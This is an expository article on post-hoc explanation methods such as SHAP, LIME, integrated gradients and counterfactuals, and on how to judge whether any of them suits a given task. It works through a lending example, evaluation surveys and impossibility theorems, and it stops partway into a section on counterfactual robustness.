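# Task fit of post-hoc explanation methods, and how to tell when none suits the task

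## What post-hoc explainers compute and what it means for one to suit a task

A post-hoc explanation method, or explainer, is an algorithm that takes a trained machine-learning model, and usually one input to it, and returns a description of the model's behaviour. Nobody can follow a model built from hundreds of decision trees or millions of numerical weights by reading it, so an explainer provides something shorter, such as a list of the input features that counted most, without changing the model. Interpretable models, such as a short decision tree or a points table, need no explainer because people can read them directly.

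Dozens of explainers exist, and they return quite different things. Chaszczewicz (2023), in *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?*, traced the history of explainers for images, text and graphs and found a similar pattern in each. Researchers introduced a method with a simple demonstration, later tests cast doubt on it, and further tests gave conflicting results about when it was reliable. Chaszczewicz concluded that none of these methods is reliable regardless of the task. So anyone with a particular task has to ask whether any available explainer helps with it, and what is missing if none does.

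### What the main explainers return

A small invented lending model is enough to compare them. It computes a score from an applicant's yearly income and debt, both in thousands of pounds, and age in years:

score = 0.1 × income − 0.2 × debt + 0.05 × age − 4.25

The model approves the loan if the score is zero or more. One applicant is 25, earns £30,000 and owes £5,000. Her score is −1, so the model rejects her application. The average applicant is 45, earns £40,000, owes £4,000 and scores 1.2. The model is too simple to need an explainer, but its simplicity lets a reader check every explanation by hand.

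Feature attributions give each input feature a score for its part in a prediction. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduced SHAP, which starts from the average prediction and adds the applicant's features one at a time. It records how much the expected prediction changes at each step, then averages these changes over every order in which the features could be added. The scores add up to the applicant's prediction minus the average prediction. For a linear model whose features vary independently, each score is the feature's weight times its difference from the feature's average. The applicant gets 0.1 × (30 − 40) = −1 for income, −0.2 × (5 − 4) = −0.2 for debt and 0.05 × (25 − 45) = −1 for age. These scores total −2.2, which is the change from the average prediction of 1.2 to the applicant's prediction of −1.

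*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME, which explains a model's output for a single input by scoring features. LIME makes many altered copies of the input, runs the model on each, and fits a linear model with a limited number of features to the results, counting copies more heavily the closer they are to the original. The linear model's weights are the feature scores. They describe the original model's behavior near that input and may be wrong elsewhere.

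A feature's gradient is the rate at which the output changes as that feature moves slightly from its present value. For an image classifier, the gradients of all the pixels together form a saliency map. In the lending model, the gradients are the three weights, which are the same for everyone. Gradients can mislead when the model is nonlinear. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives the example of a function that climbs from 0 to 1 as its only input goes from 0 to 1, then stays flat. At an input of 2 the gradient is zero, although only that input could have raised the output. The paper's method, integrated gradients, averages each feature's gradient along the straight line from a chosen reference input, such as a black image, to the actual input, then multiplies that average by the feature's change between the two. The resulting scores sum to the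 difference between the model's outputs at the reference and actual inputs.

Scores depend a good deal on the reference. Integrated gradients reproduce the SHAP scores above when the reference is the average applicant, but when it is all zeros, the applicant's income scores +3 instead of −1. Both calculations are correct, but they compare her with different people. Methods can also disagree when they share a reference. Take a function that returns the smaller of two numbers, with inputs 1 and 3 and a reference of zero for both. Sundararajan and colleagues point out that integrated gradients give all the credit to the 1, while the averaging behind SHAP splits it equally, and that preferring either result is somewhat subjective.

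Other explainers return no feature scores. *Anchors* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2018) proposed one that returns an if-then rule, called an anchor. Among inputs that satisfy the rule, the model gives the same output at least, say, 95% of the time, however the other features vary. That percentage is the rule's precision, and its coverage is the share of inputs it applies to. For a model trained on loans from the Lending Club website, one anchor was that if the FICO score (a common American credit score) is 649 or less, the model predicts a bad loan.

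A counterfactual explanation is a small change to the input that would have changed the output. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, illustrate it with a person who was refused a loan on an income of £30,000 but would have got it on £45,000. Nearest examples are similar cases from the data. Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025), in *Explanations are a Means to an End*, use both the most similar case with the same prediction and the most similar case with a different one.

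Much recent work on explaining language models uses sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to rewrite the language model's internal activity as a sum of a few components, called features, chosen from many thousands. Researchers label a feature by looking at the texts that activate it, and the explanation for a new text is the list of features it activates. Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, surveyed 617 explainability papers from three leading machine-learning conferences in 2023 and 2024. They classed 31% under concept-based explanations, which include sparse autoencoders, and 18% under feature attribution and saliency maps.

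### One loan model, four tasks

A task consists of a question, a correct answer, a person who must give it, the information that person has, and a score. Guo and colleagues express this in decision theory as a set of possible actions, an unknown state of the world, a utility for each pairing of action and state, and the signals that the decision-maker sees. Almost any use of an explanation fits this scheme if there is a true state that the person is unsure of, but using an explanation only to feel reassured does not.

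Four people who deal with the lending model have four different tasks. Suppose that the law forbids the lender to use age.

| Person | Question | Correct answer | Information at hand | Score | Fact needed about the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applicant | What can I change to get the loan? | Any feasible change that leads to approval | Her application and the refusal | Share of applicants whose change works | Which inputs within her reach the model approves |
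| Loan officer | Should the bank lend to this person? | Yes, if the person would repay | The file and the model's prediction | Share of decisions that turn out right | Whether the prediction is likely to be wrong here |
| Developer | Which column of the training data is faulty? | The faulty column | The data, the model and its test accuracy | Faults found in a day's work | Whether the model relies on a column that should not matter |
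| Auditor | Does the model use age? | Yes, if age changes any decision | Freedom to run the model on any input | Share of models judged correctly | Whether age matters for anyone at all |

The applicant's task is recourse, which *Actionable Recourse in Linear Classification* (Ustun, Spangher and Liu, 2018) defines as the ability to change a model's decision by altering features that a person can act on. Her SHAP scores are a poor guide to it. Debt ranks last, at −0.2, but paying off the £5,000 would get her the loan, as would an extra £10,000 of income. SHAP measures how far she is from the average applicant, and her debt is close to average, but recourse depends on how much she can change her features. A counterfactual comes closer to what she needs, but it can require a change she can't make, since "be 45 years old" is a valid counterfactual for this model. Ustun and colleagues criticize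 the method of Wachter and colleagues for this reason, because it does not restrict the search to changes that a person can make.

The loan officer's case differs because the correct answer is a fact about the borrower. Even a flawless description of the model helps the officer only to the extent that it shows when the model is wrong. Arya, Bellamy and colleagues (2019), in *One Explanation Does Not Fit All*, suggest showing the officer similar applicants whom the model also approved. This kind of explanation does little for an applicant the bank has refused. *Generating User-friendly Explanations for Loan Denials using GANs* (2019) gives the example of a denial justified by the applicant's resemblance to "Person B", which might help an engineer but is nearly useless to the applicant.

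One rough explanation can be enough for the developer. The LIME paper describes a classifier that distinguished posts about Christianity from posts about atheism with 94% accuracy on held-out data. LIME showed that the classifier relied on words such as "Posting", which occurred in 22% of the training examples, 99% of them in the atheism class. The exact size of the word's score hardly matters, since any real reliance on it is a fault. A lending model would have the same kind of fault if it relied on the application number because the bank had filed its defaulted loans in a separate series.

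The auditor has the hardest job of the four. A single explanation can show that a model discriminates. In the anchors paper, for example, race and gender appeared in the rules for a model that predicted re-arrest, and Ribeiro and colleagues therefore called the model unfair for bail decisions. But showing that a model doesn't discriminate requires a claim about every possible applicant. If the lending score rose with age only up to 30, its gradient with respect to age would be zero for a 45-year-old, and an auditor who looked only at that applicant would clear an illegal model.

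### Baseline, gain and shortfall

An explainer helps with a task if adding its explanation improves performance. The baseline is performance with the same information but no explanation, and the gain is performance with the explanation minus the baseline. For the loan officer, the baseline information includes the model's prediction, because otherwise the gain would include any improvement that came from the prediction.

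Suppose a bank's officers decide 70% of cases correctly from the file and the prediction, and 73% when they also see SHAP scores, a gain of three points. An explainer fits a task if its gain is at least the smallest gain worth having. Someone has to set that minimum beforehand, since explanations take time to read and money to produce. If the bank had set it at five points, SHAP would not fit this task.

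Suppose also that the best possible use of the file would give 80% correct decisions. Officers could then gain at most ten percentage points, and with SHAP they gain three. The remaining seven points are the shortfall.

The candidate set is the list of explainers, with their settings, that someone has considered for the task. It includes settings because one method can give opposite answers with two different reference inputs, as in the example where income scored −1 or +3. A verdict that no explainer suits a task applies only to the specified task, candidate set and baseline, so changing any of them requires a new test.

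### Why an explanation fails to help

When people do no better with an explanation than without it, there are four possible reasons, and each calls for a different remedy.

Someone may have picked the wrong method when a suitable one was available. Moshkovitz and colleagues asked 34 researchers and practitioners how they chose their explainers. Of these, 52.9% cited ease of implementation or good documentation, 47.1% cited popularity, and 29.4% cited rigorous research behind the method. The sample is small, but choosing a method for its convenience or popularity would produce bad matches. The remedy is to choose a more suitable method, which takes little work if one is already in a software library.

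A task may also need information that no candidate method provides. Ustun and colleagues argue that this is true of recourse and the usual explainers, because the explanations do not reveal changes that a person can make, and such a change may exist even when a method finds none. *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2026) defines informativeness precisely. It starts from all the models that a user considers possible and keeps those that agree with the known prediction. An explanation is informative if it narrows the ways in which the remaining models could behave on other inputs. If it does not, better design or training will not help, and the user needs another method or a direct test of the model.

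Sometimes an explanation contains the right information, but people cannot use it. Ribeiro and colleagues observed in the LIME paper that nobody can understand a prediction based on hundreds or thousands of features, even if they can see every weight. Two years later they criticised LIME itself on similar grounds, because its weights require mental arithmetic and don't show where they stop applying. A reader who sees that "not" counted towards a positive prediction for one film review may expect the same in the next review, where it counts against one. The remedy in such cases is to show fewer features, replace the weights with a rule, or give users some training.

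An explainer may also add little because the person already does about as well as the information allows. If the loan officers had started at 79%, with 80% as the ceiling, no explainer could have added more than one percentage point. The bank would do better to collect more information about its applicants or to leave its officers alone. Guo and colleagues recommend calculating the possible gain, the formal value of an explanation, before running an experiment.

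A trial that finds no gain is compatible with all four reasons, so telling them apart takes other evidence. Trials of several methods on the same task can expose a bad choice of method. Chen, Johnson and colleagues (2022), in *Use-Case-Grounded Simulations for Explanation Evaluation*, separate missing information from information that people fail to use by training an algorithm on exactly what study participants would see and measuring how often it predicts the right answer. If the algorithm succeeds where people fail, what they saw contained the necessary information. If the algorithm fails too, the information is probably missing, though a weak algorithm or too little training data would produce the same result. A baseline close to the best attainable score shows that the explanations had little room to improve performance.

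### The demand for tests on tasks

The call to judge explanations by what people can do with them goes back to Doshi-Velez and Kim's *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (2017). They complained that evaluators mostly relied on knowing a good explanation when they saw one, and proposed three levels of testing, each requiring fewer resources and being less specific than the one before.

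Application-grounded evaluation tests whether explanations help real users do their real task better, such as doctors making diagnoses. Doshi-Velez and Kim wanted these trials to include explanations written by people for comparison. Human-grounded evaluation simplifies the task so that lay participants can do it. In forward simulation, participants predict the model's output for a given input, and in counterfactual simulation, they work out what would have to change for the output to change. Functionally-grounded evaluation involves no people and measures a formal property of the explanation, such as how few features it uses. Doshi-Velez and Kim considered this most appropriate when experiments with people had already shown that the kind of model or explanation was useful.

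Researchers have mostly evaluated explanations without users. In the survey of 617 papers, 56% reported tests of faithfulness, meaning how closely an explanation matches what the model does, and 11% included a study with users. (A language model did the counting and agreed with the human checkers on 88% of a sample of 25 answers.) At the middle level of evaluation, the simplified task may leave out something that matters in the real one. Liao, Zhang and colleagues note in *Connecting Algorithmic Research and Usage Contexts* that forward simulation does not measure whether an explanation conveys the model's uncertainty. A loan officer needs to know that uncertainty to decide when to overrule the model.

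Doshi-Velez and Kim also imagined a large table with real tasks as rows, methods as columns, and each method's performance on each task in the cells. Patterns in a well-filled table could help predict which methods were promising for a new task. They expected the table to be expensive to build, because every cell requires an evaluation in a real application.

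## Matching explainers to tasks on paper

The easiest way to look for a suitable explainer, without running an experiment, is to write down the question the user has to answer and the question a user could answer from each explainer's output, then rule out the explainers whose questions don't match. The best-known aid for this is the XAI (explainable AI) Question Bank, a list of questions that people ask about AI systems.

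### The XAI Question Bank

Liao, Gruen and Miller (2020), in *Questioning the AI*, sorted post-hoc explainers by the form of their output and worked out which of six kinds of question each form could answer. The table below reverses their list so that readers can start from the question.

| Kind of question | What the user wants to know | Explainers that can answer it |
|---|---|---|
| How | How does the model decide in general? | Feature importance for the whole model; a decision tree or rules that approximate it |
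| Why | Why did this input get this output? | Feature attributions; local rules; similar examples; counterfactuals; approximating trees or rules |
| Why not | Why did it not get a different output? | Counterfactuals; approximating trees or rules |
| What if | What would the output be if this feature changed? | Plots of the output against a feature; approximating trees or rules |
| How to be that | What change would bring a different output? | Counterfactuals; plots of the output against a feature |
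| How to still be this | What could change without affecting the output? | Local rules; similar examples; plots of the output against a feature |

Some of these matches are partial. For example, a decision tree that approximates the whole model can explain one applicant's rejection only if the tree also rejects that applicant.

Three of the four people who deal with the lending model can use the table to check whether it covers their question. The applicant's question is "how to be that", so counterfactuals stay on her list and SHAP, which appears only under "why", comes off it. The auditor's question about age belongs under "how". The loan officer wants to know whether the prediction is likely to be wrong, and no row covers that.

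The question bank does have a category for the officer's question. Liao and her co-authors added three categories, covering the training data, the output and the model's performance, bringing the total to nine. But they matched no explainer to these three. A lender would answer questions of these kinds from its records, by reporting where the data came from or how often the model errs on applicants of a certain type.

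### Questions with no explainer

To see how well the nine categories covered real needs, Liao and colleagues interviewed 20 designers and other practitioners who worked on AI products at IBM. The interviews yielded 170 questions that users had asked or might ask, and 46 of them fitted none of the categories. The researchers set aside 22 of the 46, such as a request for the summary of an article, because they had little to do with AI in general. Of the remaining 148 questions, 24 (16%) fitted none of the categories.

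Some of the 24 were about how the system would adapt over time or how a user could alter it. Others were follow-up questions about why the model used a certain feature or data source, or requests to define a term. A few users wanted to know about other people's experience with the system. Explainers don't help with most of these because they describe a trained model as it stands, and can't show how next year's version will differ or why the developers chose a dataset.

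The 16% figure understates the gap, because the other 124 questions include ones about data, output and performance. For instance, users often asked how to make the best use of the output, and the answer depends on the rest of their work as much as on the model.

Explainers also disappointed people whose questions did fit a category. One designer worked on a tool that predicted sales. LIME would attribute a bad forecast for a pair of trousers to their boot cut, but she wanted to know whether a skinny cut would have changed the forecast. Checking the table in advance can reveal mismatches like this one, where the user has a "what if" question and the explainer is meant for "why" questions.

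The table is less useful when the same words can stand for different tasks. Users of another product, which predicted late deliveries, asked why a delivery would be late. If the reason was the weather, they could do nothing, but a smaller problem might need only a quick phone call. A feature attribution answers this "why" question with the model's reasons for predicting a delay, but the users need the cause of the delay itself. The two may coincide, but the method doesn't guarantee it. Liao and colleagues themselves advise starting from what the user will do next.

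The interviews are a limited guide to what people need. All the participants worked for one company, and they reported their users' questions second-hand. They mentioned only three "what if" and "how to be" questions, perhaps because few commercial products offered such explanations at the time and people seldom ask for something they have never seen. The products also leaned towards analytics and decision support, so probably few of the users were in the position of a refused loan applicant.

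### Grading the evidence for each use

An explainer is a candidate for a task when it answers the question the task raises. In *Explainable Machine Learning for Public Policy*, Amarasinghe and colleagues (2023) also graded how much evidence supported each match. They identified five uses for explanations in systems that help public agencies decide where to step in, such as one that flags police officers at risk of misconduct.

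They gave one star to a group of methods that might apply to a use but that no study with people had shown to be effective for it. Two stars meant a study had found some benefit on a simplified task or with stand-in users. Three stars meant at least one method in the group had improved results for real users doing their real task with real data. The grades for post-hoc explainers were as follows.

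| Use | What the explanation is for | Explanations of single predictions | Explanations of the whole model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debugging | Finding errors in the model | 2 stars | 2 stars |
| Trust and adoption | Deciding whether to use the model at all | 1 star | 1 star |
| Whether to intervene | Deciding whether to follow a prediction | 2 stars | Not applicable |
| How to intervene | Choosing the right kind of help | 1 star | Not applicable |
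| Recourse | Finding a change that would alter the decision | 2 stars | Not applicable |

No use earned three stars, so in 2023 none of the five had a post-hoc method that had passed a sound test in practice. Two of them, trust and adoption and choosing how to intervene, lacked even a convincing study on a simplified task. The same may be true of recourse. The table gives it two stars, but the accompanying text gives it one because no user studies existed, and one star fits the definitions better.

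Some studies came close to three stars. In one, anaesthetists predicted dangerous drops in patients' blood oxygen during surgery, and did better with a model's predictions and SHAP scores than with the patient data alone. But nobody measured how they did with the predictions but no SHAP scores, the baseline needed to judge the explanations. A study of fraud analysts included that comparison, but Amarasinghe and colleagues still marked it down because half the transactions shown to the analysts were fraudulent, far more than in their normal work, and the scoring treated all transactions as equally valuable.

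The stars measure evidence, so a method with one star may work well but be untested. They also apply to whole groups of methods. If a simplified test shows that LIME helps people find errors, every method that explains single predictions gets the same two stars for debugging, including methods that have never been tested this way. The grade therefore doesn't help someone choose between LIME and SHAP.

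### The selection problem

So far, a researcher has matched explainers to tasks using a table. In most software, the user does the matching, or a developer has chosen one explainer for everybody. In *Addressing the Selection Problem in Explainable AI*, Vlases and Morrison (2026) argue in three stages that this arrangement is itself a cause of failure.

The first stage establishes that explainers are specialised. A model is a function from inputs to outputs (premise 1a), and an explainer is a function that takes a model and an input and returns an explanation (1b). Different explainers may answer different questions (1c), and a user's uncertainty is always about something specific (1d). Vlases and Morrison write the user's state as ω = (x, y, φ), where x is the input, y is the model's output and φ is the gap in the user's understanding, including the reason for wanting to fill it. Of the set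 E of available explainers, only a subset, written E\*(ω), can resolve that uncertainty.

The next stage is that people express uncertainty in ordinary language (2a), but conventional interfaces require someone to choose a technique (2b), so somebody has to translate the question into a choice of explainer, ê. The last stage is that we can't assume users have the skill to do this reliably (3). Vlases and Morrison conclude from this that users will sometimes pick an explainer that does not help them, and they define the selection problem as the case where ê ∉ E\*(ω).

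The first two premises are hard to dispute, but premise 3 is a claim about people, and the support for it is indirect. Vlases and Morrison cite, among other things, a study in which people who applied the XAI Question Bank found some of its questions hard to tell apart. They leave it to future work to measure whether and how often users choose badly.

The definition also has a gap. The argument shows that E\*(ω) is a subset of E, but not that it has any members. If it is empty, every possible choice lies outside it, so the definition counts the result as a selection problem even though no better choice was available. The definition therefore merges two of the four reasons for failure, a badly chosen method and information that no candidate provides, although a better interface can fix only the first.

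The difference matters for the remedy Vlases and Morrison propose, which is to have a language model do the translation. The model identifies what kind of question the user is asking and calls the appropriate explainer. Their example uses Gemini 2.5 Flash to route questions about medical images to one of four explainers. Formally, the router is a function from the user's words to E\*(ω), and no such function exists when E\*(ω) is empty.

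Suppose the lender installs a router like this, and the rejected applicant asks whether the model will still turn her down next spring, after the bank has retrained it. No explainer of the current model can answer this. A router that must call one of its tools will probably classify her question as "how to be that" and return a counterfactual, such as that she would be approved if she earned £10,000 more. This is true of the current model, but she may well take it as an answer about next spring and act on it. If she had been given a menu of techniques instead, she could at least have noticed that none of them covered next spring.

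Developers could instruct the router to reply that none of its tools fits, an option Vlases and Morrison do not describe. Testing this option would require including questions with no suitable explainer and counting how often the router declines them, because a router that never declined could score well on a test with only answerable questions. Vlases and Morrison have not yet compared their router with an interface that just presents the same techniques, but they name that comparison as an immediate next step.

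Even a careful router can only infer φ from the user's words. A planner and an engineer debugging the model may both ask why a delivery will be late, but they need different explanations. Vlases and Morrison suggest that the system could ask about the user's goal before choosing, which seems more promising than classifying the question in a single step.

### Why a bad match goes unnoticed

People who picked an unsuitable explainer would find out if they checked whether it helped, but several surveys suggest that they seldom check. Of the 34 researchers and practitioners who told Moshkovitz and colleagues about a recent project, four had run a user study to check their explanations. Fifteen said they did not know how to check an explanation's quality, and eight had not known which method to choose. Eight had not evaluated correctness, and most of those assumed the explanations were right because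 they matched expectations.

Yet 26 of the 34 said the explainer had helped them significantly or moderately, and only one said it had not helped at all. They may be right, since someone debugging a model can see when an explanation leads to a real fault. But 20 of them listed greater trust among their goals, and an explanation can raise trust whether or not it is good. Moshkovitz and colleagues also warn that satisfied users may have been more willing to answer. The sample is small and about 70% academic, so it provides little evidence about banks or hospitals.

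The research literature gives practitioners few results to go on. Moshkovitz and colleagues found that 77% of the 617 conference papers in their survey mainly proposed a new method. Their figure of 11% for user studies is shaky. A language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, did the counting by answering 20 yes-or-no questions about each paper, and people checked only 25 of its answers, hardly more than one per question. The true rate of agreement between the model and human checkers could plausibly be anywhere from 70% to 96%. Even if none of the papers included a user study, an error rate of 12% would be enough to produce the 11% figure. The model also recorded only what papers claimed to have done.

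*Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans* (Suh, Hurley and colleagues, 2025) reports a much lower figure. Of the 18,254 papers on explainable AI that the researchers found in the Scopus database, 253 mentioned some kind of human testing in the title or abstract. The researchers read those papers, discarded 16 as off topic and found that 128, or 0.7% of the total, had tested their explanations on people.

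That percentage is almost certainly too low. To be counted, a paper had to use a word such as "human" or "user" shortly before one such as "experiment", "evaluation" or "feedback". The search terms did not include "study" or "participants", so the search could miss an abstract that reported "a user study with 40 participants". Other reviews have found more such papers. Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Human-centered Explainable AI*, identified 97 core papers with human evaluations from just five years, and a later review collected 607. Suh and colleagues reply that even a tenfold undercount would leave the share at 7%. They also cite an earlier review of 300 papers from leading AI conferences, one in five of which included an evaluation with users. The share evidently depends on which papers are searched and how, but studies with people are a clear minority in every count.

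Among the papers that Suh and colleagues read closely, 237 were on topic and used the language of human testing, but 109 of those had not tested their explanations on anyone. Of the 128 that had, 13 did not report how many people took part. In many of the 128, researchers simply asked participants whether they found the method explainable, or had them compare it with an obviously worse alternative, such as an explanation full of grammatical errors.

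*Explainable AI Cannot Advance Without Better User Studies* (Pičulin, Petek and colleagues, 2025) reviews 607 papers, all of which included user studies. It reports that most of the studies lacked a comparison with a baseline or placebo explanations, which look like explanations but carry no information about the model. Without a baseline, a study cannot measure how much an explanation improves people's performance. Most of the studies also bore little resemblance to real users and applications.

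### Ruling a method out

Although there are few good trials to consult, matching an explainer to a task on paper can justify rejecting it, provided that the match is based on the information in the explanation rather than the labels in a table. The applicant's SHAP scores were −1 for income, −0.2 for debt and −1 for age. A second lending model might score people with no debt exactly as it scores people who owe £5,000, because they have no record of repaying anything, and give slightly higher scores at other levels of debt, so that the average score stays the same. This model also rejects her with a score of −1 and gives her the same three SHAP scores. Paying off her debt would get her the loan under the original model but not under this one. Since the explanation is identical in both cases, she could not work out from it whether to pay off her debt, however well she was trained to read it.

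The rejection holds only given what she knows. If the bank had told her that its model was linear and that the average applicant owed £4,000, she could have worked out that each extra £1,000 of debt lowered her score by 0.2 points, and that clearing all £5,000 would raise it by the one point she needed. SHAP would then have answered a question that the table assigns to other methods. When the labels don't match, it is worth looking for such a pair of models, and finding one shows that the method doesn't suit the task.

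No comparable argument on paper can show that an explainer helps. Counterfactuals answer the applicant's question by design, but the one she receives may call for a change she can't make, such as being 45 years old, or one she had already thought of. She may also misunderstand it. Only a trial would show how often these problems occur. Amarasinghe and colleagues looked for user studies of recourse in public policy and found none for any class of method.

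## What proofs rule out

SHAP could not help the applicant because two lending models had the same SHAP scores for her, but only one would approve her once she cleared her debt. Several theorems prove that similar pairs exist for a wide range of questions, explainers and models.

### Two models with the same SHAP score

Two models each have a single feature, which is equally likely to be 1, 2, 3 or 4. Here are their outputs.

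| Feature value | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | Average output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0 | 1 | 2 | −1 | 0.5 |
| Model B | 2 | 1 | 0 | −1 | 0.5 |

With only one feature, the SHAP score is the output minus the average output. At the value 2, it is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 for both models. Suppose a user at 2 wants a higher output. Moving to 3 raises the output to 2 under model A but lowers it to 0 under model B. The user can't tell from the score which model applies, but can find out by running the model once at 3.

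The SHAP score at 2 depends on model A's output at 4, which has nothing to do with the user's question. If the output at 4 were c instead of −1, the model's average output would be (3 + c)/4 and the SHAP score at 2 would be (1 − c)/4. Setting c to 1 makes the score 0, and setting it to 5 makes the score −1, but moving from 2 to 3 still raises the output by 1. So the score can be positive, zero or negative while the model behaves identically in the part of the range the user cares about.

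### When SHAP is no better than guessing

In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) proved that pairs like this exist very generally. They treat the user's question as a statistical test between two hypotheses about the model. For the user above, the null hypothesis is that the output rises with the feature near its present value, and the alternative is that it falls. The user looks at the feature scores and rejects the null hypothesis with some probability, which can be between 0 and 1 because the user may toss a coin to decide.

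Specificity is the probability that the user keeps the null hypothesis when it is true, and sensitivity is the probability that the user rejects it when the alternative is true. Each is the worst case over all models that fit the relevant hypothesis. A user who ignores the explanation and rejects 30% of the time has a specificity of 0.7 and a sensitivity of 0.3. Guessing gives a sum of 1 whatever the rejection rate, so an explanation helps in this sense only if it raises the sum above 1.

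The theorem covers feature attributions that are complete and linear. Completeness means that the scores add up to the model's output for this input minus its average output over some reference data:

φ₁ + φ₂ + … + φₚ = f(x) − E[f(X)]

Linearity applies when the model is a sum of separate functions of one feature each. Every feature must then get the score that its own function would give it alone. SHAP has both properties, and so do integrated gradients for reasonably smooth models. For any such method, and any rule for reading its scores, Bilodeau and colleagues proved that

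specificity + sensitivity ≤ 1

The last step of the proof uses two models with the same scores, one that rises near the input and one that falls. The user sees the same explanation for both and so rejects the null hypothesis with the same probability, p. The rising model limits specificity to 1 − p, and the falling model limits sensitivity to p, so specificity and sensitivity add up to at most 1.

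The harder step is to show that such a pair always exists. Bilodeau and colleagues fix the model's behaviour near the input however they like. Outside that neighbourhood, they attach a straight line and adjust its slope until the average output produces the score they want, as the output at 4 did in the example. Completeness makes the score depend on the average output, and linearity lets them change one feature's score without changing the others. They can build infinitely many pairs for each question.

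The construction needs some reference data outside the neighbourhood, and one training example is enough. The user must also consider models with bends like these possible. Neural networks of ordinary size can have such bends, because the most common kind computes piecewise linear functions. The theorem does not apply if the user knows the model is linear, as the applicant did after the bank told her.

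Simple gradients are not complete, and the theorem does not cover them. For a small enough change to the input, a gradient does show whether the output will rise or fall, unless the gradient is zero. How small the change must be depends on the model, and the gradient does not reveal it. (The paper's formal version assumes that one size of change would serve for every differentiable model, which is too strong, since a model can be flat at the input and climb steeply as close to it as one likes.)

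### Recourse and spurious features

The theorem applies to two common tasks. In recourse, the user asks whether raising or lowering a feature would increase the output more, on average over a stated range. In detecting spurious features, the user asks whether changing a feature that should not matter, such as the pixels of a watermark on an X-ray, changes the output at all. For both tasks, the worst-case bound for SHAP and integrated gradients is the same as for guessing.

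Bilodeau and colleagues cite a 2021 study of eligibility rules for cancer trials, in which Liu and colleagues took Shapley values (the averages behind SHAP) near zero to mean that a rule had no effect on the hazard ratio, a measure of patients' survival. The theorem assumes features with more than a few possible values, so it does not strictly cover eligibility rules, which are either in force or not. The inference is still unsafe, because opposite effects can cancel. Suppose the hazard ratio is 0.8 with neither of two rules, 0.9 with either one alone and 0.8 with both. Adding a rule raises the ratio by 0.1 if the other is absent and lowers it by 0.1 if the other is present, so both rules get a Shapley value of zero.

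A worst-case result would matter little if the bad cases were rare, so Bilodeau and colleagues also looked at a family of simple one-feature models, such as ax² − x, where a is drawn at random from a standard normal distribution. Take the input 1 and reference data split evenly between −0.8 and 0.8. The slope at the input is 2a − 1 and the SHAP score is 0.36a − 1, so their signs differ whenever a lies between 0.5 and about 2.8, which happens in 31% of draws. They state that the sign is wrong at least a quarter of the time for a broad set of reference data, but their proof assumes that the data average zero, and with other averages the error can be much rarer.

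### The experiments on trained networks

The theorem leaves open whether networks trained on real data behave better than the constructed ones. Bilodeau and colleagues tested this on five standard tabular datasets, including one on credit approval, and three sets of small images. They trained ten networks on each dataset, differing only in their random starting point, and explained 20 test inputs per network. To get the correct answers, they made 20 copies of each input, moved one feature by up to 10% of its range in either direction, and ran the network on every copy.

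For recourse, they compared the network's average output when the feature increased with its average when the feature decreased, then checked whether the feature's score exceeded a threshold in the cases where increasing it was better. For spurious features, they checked whether large positive or negative scores identified the features that changed the output most. SHAP and integrated gradients performed close to guessing in almost every test. On tabular data, plain gradients, LIME and SmoothGrad (which averages the gradients of many slightly altered copies of the input) sometimes did much better. On images, every method performed close to guessing.

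The recourse test put SHAP at a disadvantage because its rule treats a positive score as a reason to raise the feature and ignores the feature's distance from the average. In the lending model, the applicant's income has a score of −1 because she earns less than average, yet earning more would help her. The rule therefore gets her income wrong, even though the model is linear. Dividing the score by her distance from the average, −10, would recover the correct weight of 0.1. Bilodeau and colleagues chose the rule because published applications use scores this way.

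So some of SHAP's poor showing may come from the reading rule rather than from missing information. The results for integrated gradients fit this suspicion, since they were generally worse when the reference was each feature's average than when it was each feature's minimum. A value below the reference can flip the sign of the score, and no value can lie below the minimum. The theorem does not have this weakness, because it holds for every reading rule, including those that use the applicant's own figures. The image tests are limited in a different way, because they covered single pixels, which few users would want to know about.

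### What direct queries cost

In the four-value example, one run of the model answered the question. Bilodeau and colleagues worked out how many runs it takes in the general case to detect a spurious feature. Their test is to run the model at n random points in the range of interest and conclude that the feature matters if the output changes at any of them. The test has no false positives, but it can miss a change confined to a narrow part of the range.

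To limit that risk, the user has to know how steep the model can be. Suppose that the output changes by at most L for each unit of change in the feature, that the range has width δ, and that the smallest change worth detecting is ε. The output then needs some distance to climb to ε and come down again, and the paper gives the sensitivity as

1 − (1 − 2ε/(Lδ))ⁿ

With L = 1, a range of 0.05 and a change of 0.01, each run has a 40% chance of detecting the change, and five runs together have a 92% chance. The formula slightly overestimates the chance of detection, because a change that peaks at the very end of the range occupies only half as much of it. Detecting such a change with 90% probability takes 11 runs.

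The number of model runs required grows steeply when several features may matter only in combination. For ten pixels of a watermark, Bilodeau and colleagues estimate that a sensitivity above 90% takes roughly 20,000 runs, and each further pixel multiplies that number by 2.5. A change that peaks in a corner of the ten-pixel range would take about a thousand times as many runs. They also proved that no way of choosing the points can avoid this kind of growth in the worst case. Checking the pixels one at a time would take only about a hundred runs, but it would miss any effect that appears only when two of them change together.

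Proving that a feature is harmless with a finite number of runs requires assuming a limit on the model's steepness. The comparison with SHAP is still fair, because Bilodeau and colleagues note that their impossibility result also holds for models with limited steepness.

### Advice that has to jump

The theorem assumes completeness, which counterfactuals do not satisfy, so it does not apply to the counterfactual explainer, the one that came closest to meeting the applicant's needs. Fokkema, de Heide and van Erven (2023), in *Attribution-based Explanations that Provide Recourse Cannot be Robust*, proved a different limit that does apply to counterfactuals. They count anything that assigns each feature a number as an attribution, including the list of changes in a counterfactual, and they consider two properties one might want from it, recourse and robustness.

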